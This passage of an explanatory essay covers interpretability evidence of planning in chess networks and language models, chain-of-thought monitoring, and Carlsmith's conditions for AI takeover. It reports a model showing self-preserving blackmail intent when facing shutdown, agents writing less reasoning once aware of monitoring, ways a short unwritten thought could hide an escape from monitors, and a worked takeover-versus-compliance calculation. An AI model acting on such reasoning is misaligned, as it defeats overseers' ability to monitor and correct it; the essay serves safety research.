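Someone who had studied only the look-ahead in Leela's network would expect it to capture on f1. The network represents the line, and this raises the capture's probability, but another learned preference outweighs it. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking depends on a system's plans deciding what it does, and finding a planner inside a network does not show that they do. Researchers have to test the planner's influence on the final action in many kinds of situation, because a test limited to puzzles that Leela solves would have missed this problem.

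A network may also have found a move that it does not play. Someone who saw only the queen's retreat would reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the network had missed a checkmate in two. Likewise, an agent that never acts on a harmful plan may still have worked one out. If a trained habit of caution stops the agent from acting on the plan, that is better than nothing, but its developers need to know how easily the habit could fail.

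Leela's dislike of sacrifices is fairly easy to override. A single change to the activations recovers the winning move in most of the forgotten puzzles. Switching the search back on also recovers the winning moves, given enough computation, although the final layer gives them low probabilities, so the search takes longer to find them. Developers who gave an agent more test-time compute, or trained it to be less cautious, might see it carry out plans that it had been computing all along. Nobody knows whether caution in large language models is as easy to override as a chess network's dislike of sacrifices, but Sandmann and colleagues point to similar reversals in language models, where middle layers contained a correct answer and later layers replaced it, either to match false examples in the prompt or to agree with the user.

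## Planning in language models before anything is written

A language model writes one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It cannot take a token back, and the right choice of token may depend on a word that comes later. Someone who handles financial records is "an accountant", but someone who studies living organisms is "a biologist". To choose between "a" and "an", the model needs some information about the profession it will name next. Otherwise it may write "a" and then have to continue with "accountant", which is ungrammatical, or switch to another word, such as "bookkeeper".

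Researchers could look for a future move on a particular square in the chess network, but in language models they look for future words. *ParaScopes* (2025) studies the information that activations often contain about text the model has yet to write. But Hanna and Ameisen argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that decoding a future word is not enough to show planning. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens even though counting in twos takes no planning.

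A probe can also give the right answer when the model does not represent it. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to decode information about routes that a language model had not chosen. In one version of the experiment, a probe that could recognise the chosen route could find the answer by elimination. After Sion matched the test cases to remove this shortcut, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The model may still have represented those routes in a form that the probe could not read.

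Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to write that word at least two tokens later.
- *Backward planning*: the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

Suppose a model has read "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two words later, the model meets the condition for forward planning. But the next word is "is", which the model could predict without knowing the capital, so this is probably not backward planning.

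A model can meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions by planning a single word, even if it never compares that word with an alternative, so their definition is less demanding in this respect than Bush and colleagues'.

### Planning to write "an accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They gave each model unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and recorded whether it continued with "a" or "an".

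All five models were right more than 80% of the time when the answer was "a". This is weak evidence of planning, because "a" is much more common than "an" in English and a model could do well by always choosing it, as the two smallest models did. When the answer was "an", the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models were sometimes right, and only the 14-billion-parameter model was right more than 80% of the time.

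The smaller models failed even though they could work out the later word. In another task, the models had to continue a sentence about five dogs, four of which had left. Models below 14 billion parameters could calculate that one dog remained, but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen used *transcoders* to find out how the successful models chose the article. Transcoders are extra networks that imitate part of each layer using many *features*, most of which are inactive at any moment. Ideally, each feature responds to a single concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they activated other features that made "an" more likely.

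The researchers then changed these planning features. Setting them to zero in cases that a model had got right made it less likely to write "an". Multiplying them by five in cases that a model had got wrong made "an" much more likely. This worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models too, which suggests that they have an early version of the same mechanism. These two models had far fewer planning features active when they failed than when they succeeded. Boosting random features did not help, and changing the planning features had almost no effect where the right answer was "a". The models seem to need the plan mainly to overcome their usual preference for "a".

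Hanna and Ameisen also tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly because the two words often appear together. They changed the planning features again but froze all the others, so that any effect had to be direct. Removing the planning features now did less harm, and boosting them hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the useful effect must therefore pass through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an".

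A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word. That explanation is less plausible for "is 1" in the sentence about the dogs, where the models used similar planning features. The evidence for planning is good, but it shows the models planning only one word beyond the next one.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found signs of the same ability in much smaller models. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using questions whose answers were nouns such as "eye" or "heart". They steered each model by adding, at the question mark, the average difference between its activations for questions with one answer and for questions with the other. This changed the answer and shifted the balance between "a" and "an" in every model.

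These results are compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's. A small model's planned noun may shift the probability of "an" without making it the most likely choice. Steering can make such a weak mechanism visible. Maar and colleagues' steering may also have added information about the article itself, which Hanna and Ameisen's freezing test was designed to separate out.

### Rhyming couplets

A rhyme gives a model more time to plan. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

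Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. One such line was "His hunger was a powerful habit", which drops the word "like". Suppressing the features worked only at the line break.

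The researchers also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. For example, after a line about the moon's gentle light, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This is good evidence of both forward and backward planning. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some plans.

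Hanna and Ameisen found, by contrast, that Qwen-3 models usually started the second line with little planning. Near the end of the line, features that track its length caused the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models switch to a chosen rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a moderate success, since the best model found a rhyme only about 60% of the time without intervention.

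But the rest of the line did not seem to prepare for the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from lines written with and without steering. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme and let it finish each line. It reached the new rhyme about equally often whether or not the line had been written with steering. A small minority of circuits in the larger models did plan short phrases, such as "in the night".

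Maar and colleagues used steering to change the rhyme in all 23 models they tested. Gemma2 9B, for instance, followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Researchers tested backward planning by deleting a couplet's first line and the last word of its second, then asking the model to fill in the missing word. If the second line had been written to lead to its rhyme, it should suggest that rhyme even without the first line. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance.

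Part of the planning mechanism in Gemma2 9B has been traced to two attention heads. In one couplet, the model would have written that a brick house had stood for years, enduring "every trick". Steering changed the ending to "sun and rain". Changing only the two heads produced 89% of the steering's effect on that choice. Across four couplets, the share ranged from 59% to 93%.

### Where the couplet studies disagree

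Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line. At the line break, steering had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The last word is part of the prompt, so if a model rhymes by looking back at "fright" whenever it needs a rhyme, changing its representation of "fright" is a lot like giving it a different first line. A rhyme that the model stores at the line break and uses from there is better evidence of a plan.

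In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for such planning in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Their probes detected rhyme information at the line break in many of the models, and the signal was stronger in larger ones. But in ordinary text, probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did.

They then copied activations between couplets with different rhymes. In Gemma-3-27B, copying the line-break activations at the best layer made the model adopt the other couplet's rhyme in 63% of cases. In every other model the effect was close to zero. Those models kept relying on the last word of the first line, even when a probe could read the rhyme at the line break. Their activations there may contain the rhyme only because attention copied it from the word before.

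In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads about halfway through the network carry information about the rhyme to the line break. Changing their output along this route recovered about 90% of the full effect. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of couplets, so this percentage is rough.

| Study | Models | Did changing the line break change the rhyme? | Did the words before the rhyme prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
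| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Yes, in the poems they examined |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | Clearly in only two sizes of Gemma | Yes, at least slightly in all |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion parameters | They changed features at the end of the first line, which often worked in larger models | Little sign of it |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | Only in Gemma-3-27B | Not measured |

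The disagreement about the line break comes mostly from differences between the models. Ma and Rui got the same result when they repeated their test with steering, and Maar and colleagues also singled out the 27-billion-parameter Gemma in separate experiments. Size alone cannot explain the difference, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama did not show the effect. Tokenization cannot be the whole explanation either. Gemma splits a comma and a line break into two tokens, while Qwen and Llama treat them as one, but smaller Gemma-3 models split text the same way as the larger one and do not use the line break. Nobody has yet identified what in Gemma's design or training makes the difference.

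The disagreement about backward planning probably comes mainly from differences between the tests. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line suggests its rhyme at all, with a thousand lines for each rhyme, so they could detect a small effect. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a new line helped a model they were already pushing towards the rhyme, and a strong push could hide a small benefit. Both results make sense if Qwen-3 prepares only the last few words of a line.

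### Unspoken words in larger Claude models

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, looks for similar representations in newer and more capable models. Its main tool, the *Jacobian lens*, finds a direction in the activations for each token in the model's vocabulary. Pushing the activations in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write that token next or later. The researchers can then list the words most active at each layer, even if the model never writes them.

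When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to rhyme with "night", its representation of "fight" was active at the start of the second line, and the model ended the line with "coming fight". When the researchers swapped that representation for that of "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead. Changing the planned rhyme also changed the word before it, as in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The method also revealed longer chains of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" without writing any steps. The most active number was first the intermediate result 21, then 42 in a later layer, and then the answer, 49. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on an animal that spins webs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps changed the answer as expected in 70% of 50 two-step questions.

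In an experiment closer to choosing an action, a model had to choose between A and B after learning whether its last choice had made it happy or sad. Depending on the result, representations of words such as "repeat" or "switch" became active. When the researchers swapped these representations, the model's choice flipped. The model had selected a simple strategy in its activations and acted on it, though the prompt had named both options.

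The researchers also gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it reads emails about an executive's affair and learns that the executive plans to shut the model down. Before the model had written anything, words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival" became active. These words show that the model had recognised the opportunity for blackmail, but they don't show that it had planned a sequence of steps.

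In the same scenario, the researchers suppressed words that marked the situation as fake, such as "fictional" and "simulation". Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Unspoken representations can therefore affect whether a model acts harmfully, but this experiment concerned the model's beliefs about the situation and did not test for a hidden plan.

The set of active words seems to be small. The researchers typically found about 25 at each point, many of them closely related. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six remained active at a time. It also had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while holding another idea in mind. A complicated strategy could be hard to keep in such a small space. However, the lens detects only concepts that fit in a single token, so it probably misses part of what the model represents.

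### How many steps fit between two words

The number of layers also limits how much a model can plan silently. In a standard transformer, information only moves up through the layers, even when it passes from earlier tokens to later ones. A result from layer 50 cannot reach layer 10 unless the model writes it down and reads it back. So writing more words helps with a long calculation only if those words record some of the intermediate results.

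*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of simple operations, such as additions, between one readable step and the next. Operations that can happen at the same time do not lengthen the chain. For example, adding eight numbers takes three rounds, because the network can add them in pairs, then add the four results in pairs, and then add the last two. In general, adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* rounds.

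For a standard transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give this approximation:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the number of activations per token in the main stream between layers, and *S* is the length of the text in tokens. The brackets mean rounding up. With 100 layers, 8,192 activations and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600 elementary operations, with 86 in each layer. Doubling the number of activations raises the depth by only about 5%, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. Because the operations are elementary, 8,600 of them amount to far fewer steps of reasoning.

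Depth has grown slowly as models have become larger. Using a slightly different way of counting, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put an upper limit on depth of 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 11,662 for the largest. The largest has 27 times as many parameters, but its depth limit is only about 2.6 times as high.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that a network with limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning between writing one word and the next. They note that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits of reasonable size cannot solve the general problem of planning in a *Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain world.

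This limit does not rule out dangerous plans. The theoretical result covers the hardest cases, and many useful plans are easier. A network can also recall a plan from its training, or consider many options at once, as the Sokoban agent did when it extended several routes in parallel. The limit applies to plans in which each step depends on the result of the previous step, and it is weaker if the model can write some of those results down.

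### Reasoning in activations

The Sokoban agent could improve its plan by thinking for longer because its memory carried over from one internal step to the next. Some designs would give language models a similar ability:

- A *looped transformer* runs the same layers several times. Running 60 layers twice gives about the depth of an ordinary network with 120, but developers could increase the number of loops much further.
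- COCONUT, a method from Meta, feeds the network's final activations back in as its next input instead of turning them into a word. With 500 such steps, the network in the example above would have a depth of about 4.3 million.
- A model with a permanent memory made of activations could continue its hidden reasoning from one task to the next. Its depth would have no fixed limit.

Some models that pass activations between steps are easier to read than others. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, writes by revising a passage over several steps and passes some information between steps as activations. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that the model keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning. One reason is that its design pushes those activations towards the representations of words, a feature that future models may lack.

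Among open models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. They would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, because those may have been shallower than GPT-4. Some reports suggest that Astra is a looped transformer. Its written reasoning is much less useful for monitoring than that of earlier OpenAI models, but the cause is unclear.

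### From a word to a strategy

In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average, whereas a takeover might take thousands of actions over weeks. A model that plans to write "rabbit" also controls every word before it, and nobody can stop it. A strategy for gaining power depends on how people and computers respond, so the model would have to predict those responses and change its plan when its predictions were wrong.

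Bush and colleagues' definition of planning also requires a model to predict where each option leads and choose the one with the better result. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented both "rabbit" and "habit", which suggests that it can keep more than one option available, but the couplet studies do not show a model predicting and comparing outcomes in this way.

An ability to plan rhymes also may not transfer to other tasks. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for planning articles and couplets, and the attention heads that carry rhymes in Gemma2 9B contribute little when it answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan piece by piece, starting with common tasks where planning improves their predictions most. A model that plans sentences well could therefore still be bad at silently planning a cyberattack.

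However, the detailed evidence against longer plans comes mostly from small models. Qwen-3 14B is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and its training may have put little pressure on it to plan. During pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still gets the correct "an" from the training text before it predicts the next word, so its mistake does not make the rest of the sentence harder to predict. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own words and actions, and a bad early choice can make it lose the reward. Hanna and Ameisen expect this to create more pressure to plan.

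## Planning in written reasoning

A language model that writes before it acts can plan much as a person does on paper. Its *written reasoning*, also called *chain of thought*, is the text it produces before giving an answer or taking an action. This text can run to many thousands of words, so it can hold far more than the rhyme or profession that a model keeps in its activations.

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its online shop to a new server. The agent might work like this:

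1. It proposes some steps: copy the customer database, then send visitors to the new server.
2. It predicts the result and finds a problem, because orders placed during the copying would be missing from the new server.
3. It revises the plan. It will copy the database, pause orders for a minute, copy the latest changes, and only then switch over.
4. It starts the copy through a *tool*, a program that the model operates by writing commands.
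5. The tool reports that the new server's disk is full. This message joins the text that the model reads before it writes its next word.
6. It plans again with the new information.

This looks like planning by Bush and colleagues' definition. The world model comes mostly from pretraining, since nobody programmed a rule about orders placed during a copy. But the text is direct evidence only that the agent forms a plan and predicts its consequences. The agent could still choose its action in some other way, as Leela's network sometimes does.

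### How writing removes the depth limit

Each token a model writes becomes input that it can use in a new pass through all its layers. The network in the earlier example can carry out about 8,600 elementary operations in sequence per token, so over 10,000 tokens it could carry out up to 86 million in sequence.

The useful figure is much lower, because a token carries little information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 passes on at most 17 bits, so the model has to write down the right information. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) includes a simple test of dependent steps, in which each fact the model looks up determines what it looks up next. Astra followed chains of ten links without writing anything and made no mistakes. Even if ten were its limit, it could follow a chain of 300 links by noting its position thirty times.

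Longer chains of reasoning also leave more room for error. If each of 300 steps has a 99% chance of being right, the whole chain has only about a 5% chance. If the model checks its work and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, that rises to about 74%. To make a long plan, a model therefore needs to revise its work as well as have space to write.

### Training on outcomes

Developers strengthen this kind of planning with reinforcement learning on outcomes. The model repeatedly attempts a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a bug in a program, and an automatic check scores only the end result. If success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0, and 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. A common method then makes every token in the successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and every token in the failed attempts less likely, with a weight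 of 0.25.

This training also strengthens some text that had nothing to do with the success. But across thousands of different tasks, a useful habit like checking a step before relying on it will appear more often in successes than in failures, so training keeps strengthening it, while the effects on irrelevant details tend to cancel out. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were well-known early results of training on tasks with checkable answers. As with the Sokoban agent, nobody has to build in a world model or a search procedure.

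Training also doesn't directly reward the model for making its written reasoning informative. It reinforces whatever reasoning helps the model succeed, whether or not a reader could tell from it what the model is doing.

### Learning when to plan

Writing a plan before every action can make an agent perform worse. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested agents in two games presented as text. In one, the agent explores a network of points and sees only its immediate surroundings. The other is Crafter, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which the agent has to stay alive, gather materials and make tools.

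They began with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and gave it no extra training. They prompted it to write a plan at every step, every second step, every fourth step and so on, or never. In both games, planning at an intermediate frequency worked clearly better than planning at every step or never planning.

A new plan is useful only if it improves on the one the agent already has. Paglieri and colleagues write the expected gain as

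A = E[V(c, p′) − V(c, p)]

Here *c* is the information in front of the agent, *p* is its current plan and *p′* is a new one. *V* is the future reward it can expect with a given plan, and *E* is an average over the new plans it might write. The agent should replan when *A* is greater than the cost, which includes computation, delay and instability. They model the cost of instability as

k · f · (1 − Q)

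where *f* is how often the agent plans, *Q* is the average quality of its plans, and *k* is a constant. An agent that makes poor plans and keeps changing them will double back and abandon half-finished jobs. As *Q* approaches 1 this cost disappears, so a better planner can afford to rethink more often. Plans also go out of date, especially if they are very detailed or the world changes quickly.

The agent does not calculate *A*, so it has to learn from experience when planning is worthwhile. Paglieri and colleagues trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, in two stages. It first learned to imitate 1,024 Crafter games in which the larger model planned every 2 to 12 steps. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for progress in the game and penalized it for the tokens it used for planning. They trained a comparison agent in the same two stages, but without any plans.

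Even during imitation, a model trained on both plans and actions learned to play better than one trained on the same actions alone. In reinforcement learning, the planning agent needed less experience to improve than the comparison agent and reached difficult achievements more consistently. It learned to make a plan, carry it out, and replan when necessary.

The researchers then had people write the plans. With human plans, the trained agent did better than it could alone and collected diamonds, which completes the game. Human plans did not have this effect on an agent trained only by imitation. Following plans is evidently a separate skill from writing them, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. Replacing the text of a plan is also a kind of causal intervention, and it changed what the agent achieved. This is good evidence that plans drove the behaviour of a small model playing a game,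 although the agent's own text may still leave out some of what drives its actions.

### How long a task an agent can finish

Current agents can complete much longer projects than a game of Crafter. The evaluation group METR measures agents by their *50% time horizon*, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is how long people with the relevant expertise typically take on tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

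An agent can finish a 27-hour task without planning 27 hours ahead. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR mentions agents that wrote a browser or a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. These projects had very precise specifications. An agent with a clear specification and tests can fix one failure after another and seldom look far ahead. By contrast, a chess move may take a strong player only a few minutes but require calculating a long line of moves exactly.

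Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

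The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62.

METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A strategy for gaining power would involve many decisions that can't be checked quickly, so success on software projects probably overstates how well these agents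 could plan such a strategy.

### Whether the text shows the plan behind the action

Developers often use one AI model as a *monitor*, to read an agent's reasoning and actions and stop the agent before it does harm. Incidents in which agents pursued their tasks recklessly have made monitoring more urgent. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call written reasoning a unique opportunity for safety, because people can look in it for an intention to misbehave, but they warn that this opportunity may be fragile.

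The argument for relying on the written reasoning is that a network's depth limits how many dependent steps it can do in one pass. A plan with hundreds of these steps won't fit in a few passes, so the model has to write some of it down, where a monitor can read it. On this view, more ambitious plans are harder to keep out of the text.

But a model may need its written reasoning and still leave out what a monitor most needs to know. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates *process*, the steps a model took, from *influence*, why it gave a particular answer. Suppose an agent compares three suppliers and recommends one. It may need to write out every price and calculation, but it can favour that supplier from the start without mentioning this in its text.

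The same problem arises with a takeover plan made of ordinary steps. An agent might write out in full how to rent a server and copy files to it, but the thought that makes this an escape from its developers' control rather than a backup can be very short.

### Harder problems with nothing written

Recent models can also do more before they need to write out their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring work are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

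The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives some of AISI's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the earlier models AISI tested was about 6 minutes.

Other researchers found a similar jump on a wider range of tasks. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put the 50% horizon for GPT-5.5 without written reasoning at about 3 minutes, and found that such horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The researchers expected horizons to reach 30 minutes at the end of the decade. When they tested Astra in September 2026, they estimated that its horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

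That 19-minute estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail all of ten imaginary sets of very long tasks. The researchers added these sets because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 real ones, which left too few hard tasks to show the limit of its ability. Without the imaginary sets, the results for short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. At 80% reliability, the horizon was only one or two minutes with either method. The jump from GPT-5.5 is also mostly in the range where human time was a poor guide to how hard METR's tasks were for AI. If the same is true here, the jump is less dramatic than it sounds.

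The results for individual tasks say more about planning:

| Task, with no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% | Too long to measure |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 15–24 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract patterns | 1% | 55% | 5–6 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | About a minute |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% | About 20 seconds |
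| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 2–3 minutes |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% | 15–32 seconds |

In the Tower of London, a puzzle psychologists use to test planning, a person rearranges coloured balls on pegs in as few moves as possible. Astra solves nearly twice as many of these puzzles as GPT-5.5, but only among those a person could solve very quickly. It does far better on mathematics, where it may recognise a familiar method, than on puzzles where it has to try combinations and discard the ones that fail. So the headline time horizon probably overstates how far Astra can plan without writing out its reasoning.

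### Why the trend may continue

Better pretraining seems to be one cause. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low et al., 2026) studied OpenAI's training methods and found that models with lower *perplexity* after pretraining reason better without writing. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. At a perplexity of 10, the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this relationship. Developers try to lower perplexity because doing so makes models more capable in general, so they may increase silent reasoning without intending to. Wang and colleagues found that some changes to a network's design also increase silent reasoning.

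Researchers have measured *controllability*, a model's ability to follow instructions about what its written reasoning should contain. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. Reinforcement learning may therefore make an agent better at planning in text while making the text a less dependable record of its thinking.

Neither measure shows that models hide plans in ordinary use. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning when it has the chance. AISI tested models' control over their reasoning only with explicit instructions, which recent models still struggled to follow over tens of thousands of words. It has no figures for how often anything similar happens without instructions. However, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored, according to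 凤凰网科技.

When Astra was released, The Stack reported that OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor Astra's reasoning. Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 paper on monitoring and then a member of OpenAI's technical staff, called such monitoring a core part of the company's safety strategy and said it had "no good substitute now". AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning.

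Commenters on the Astra estimate disagreed about how much an AI could plan in the time available. One thought that even four minutes would be more than enough for a person to consider whether to escape and how to begin. The same commenter noted that an agent on a long job could return to the question any number of times. Another doubted that 15 to 60 minutes was enough for real long-term planning or for getting past good monitors, but wasn't confident that companies would have good monitors or that the measured horizons were accurate.

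An agent could choose an aim in a short unwritten thought, but it could also return to the question many times without making progress on it. To build on such thoughts for long, a standard transformer would have to write something down or observe the results of its actions.

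## From the ability to plan to an attempt at takeover

An agent that can plan how to move a shop to a new server could use the same ability to plan an escape from its developers. But being able to plan an escape doesn't mean it would try, just as most people can plan and very few attempt a coup. In his exchange with Garfinkel, Carlsmith was mainly asking what counts as planning. His *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) sets out what must be true, besides being able to plan, before an AI *goes rogue*, his term for seeking power in harmful ways that nobody intended, with takeover as the extreme case.

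Four of his conditions concern the AI's agency:

- It can search over plans, choose one and carry it out.
- Its behaviour in the situation at hand is plan-driven.
- It sticks to its plan well enough to finish it.
- Its search includes a takeover option.

Two more conditions concern what the AI wants. It must care about causing some outcome in the world, and it must care about outcomes far enough in the future that it has time to gain power and use it. Finally, takeover must look better to the AI, all things considered, than its best alternative.

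An AI that can plan may still fail any of the other conditions. If someone asks a language model for a business plan, it may write a good one without choosing its words by predicting their effects. Leela's network can represent a winning line and then play something else. A person who resolves to go to the gym every day may give up after a week. An agent could abandon a takeover in the same way, because a takeover might take months, and the agent would have to return to its plan after every interruption and still prefer it.

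The horizon in Carlsmith's list is how far ahead the agent cares about results, which is different from METR's time horizon. An agent that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes has no time to benefit from hacking into extra computers, however capable it is.

Carlsmith thinks current agents already meet the first three conditions, and care about outcomes, at least weakly. Companies are trying to strengthen all of these because a good assistant needs them. He finds the time horizon harder to judge. Many commercial tasks are short, and nobody needs an AI that maximises its owner's money over all time, but a company might well want an AI to help it grow over five years. A long horizon could also arise by accident, for instance if an AI trained to be harmless came to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

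Developers can intervene on each condition. An AI doesn't need long-term goals to look for backdoors in code, so a system without them could do that job and help guard a more dangerous one. But the conditions don't cover every route to power-seeking. Training might teach an AI to value power for its own sake, a possibility Carlsmith sets aside because it needs a different argument.

### Why takeover might never come up

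A planner may leave takeover out of its search for two different reasons. One is that it would reject the option anyway. Carlsmith compares this to an employee who has never thought of embezzling from her company and would dismiss the idea at once if she did. The other is that the planner has overlooked an option it would have chosen. He compares this to a sociopath who feels no guilt and could profitably rob his elderly neighbour, but hasn't thought of it.

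The two people look equally honest from the outside, but only the employee stays honest once the idea occurs to her. If an AI is safe because it has overlooked takeover, its developers are relying on a very capable system to keep overlooking it.

An AI that is unlikely to think of a takeover option during any one task may still be likely to think of it over many tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is one in 10,000 per task. If the chances are independent, the AI has about a 63% chance of thinking of the option at least once in 10,000 tasks, and a more than 99% chance in 50,000. The chance per task would probably also rise as developers gave the AI more knowledge and more test-time compute, just as a larger search budget can lead AlphaGo Zero to a strange but strong move. An agent might also read about the option in a message left by another agent.

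Rejection of takeover protects better, but how well depends on the AI's reasons. An AI that rejects takeover because it doesn't want people to lose control will probably keep rejecting it as it becomes more capable, but one that does so because it would get caught may change its mind when it no longer expects to be caught.

### When takeover beats the alternative

Carlsmith makes the last condition more precise by comparing the AI's best rogue option with its best non-rogue option. The rogue option's appeal to the AI depends on how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be, and how likely success is.

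The following numbers are invented. Suppose that an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at −50. The path to takeover costs it 10 either way, because it would have to lie and it would prefer not to. Its best compliant option, which is to carry on with its job, is worth 60. If *p* is the AI's estimate of its chance of success, takeover is more attractive when

100p − 50(1 − p) − 10 > 60

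This simplifies to 150p > 120, so the AI prefers takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is above 80%. The threshold moves a good deal if the AI's values or circumstances change:

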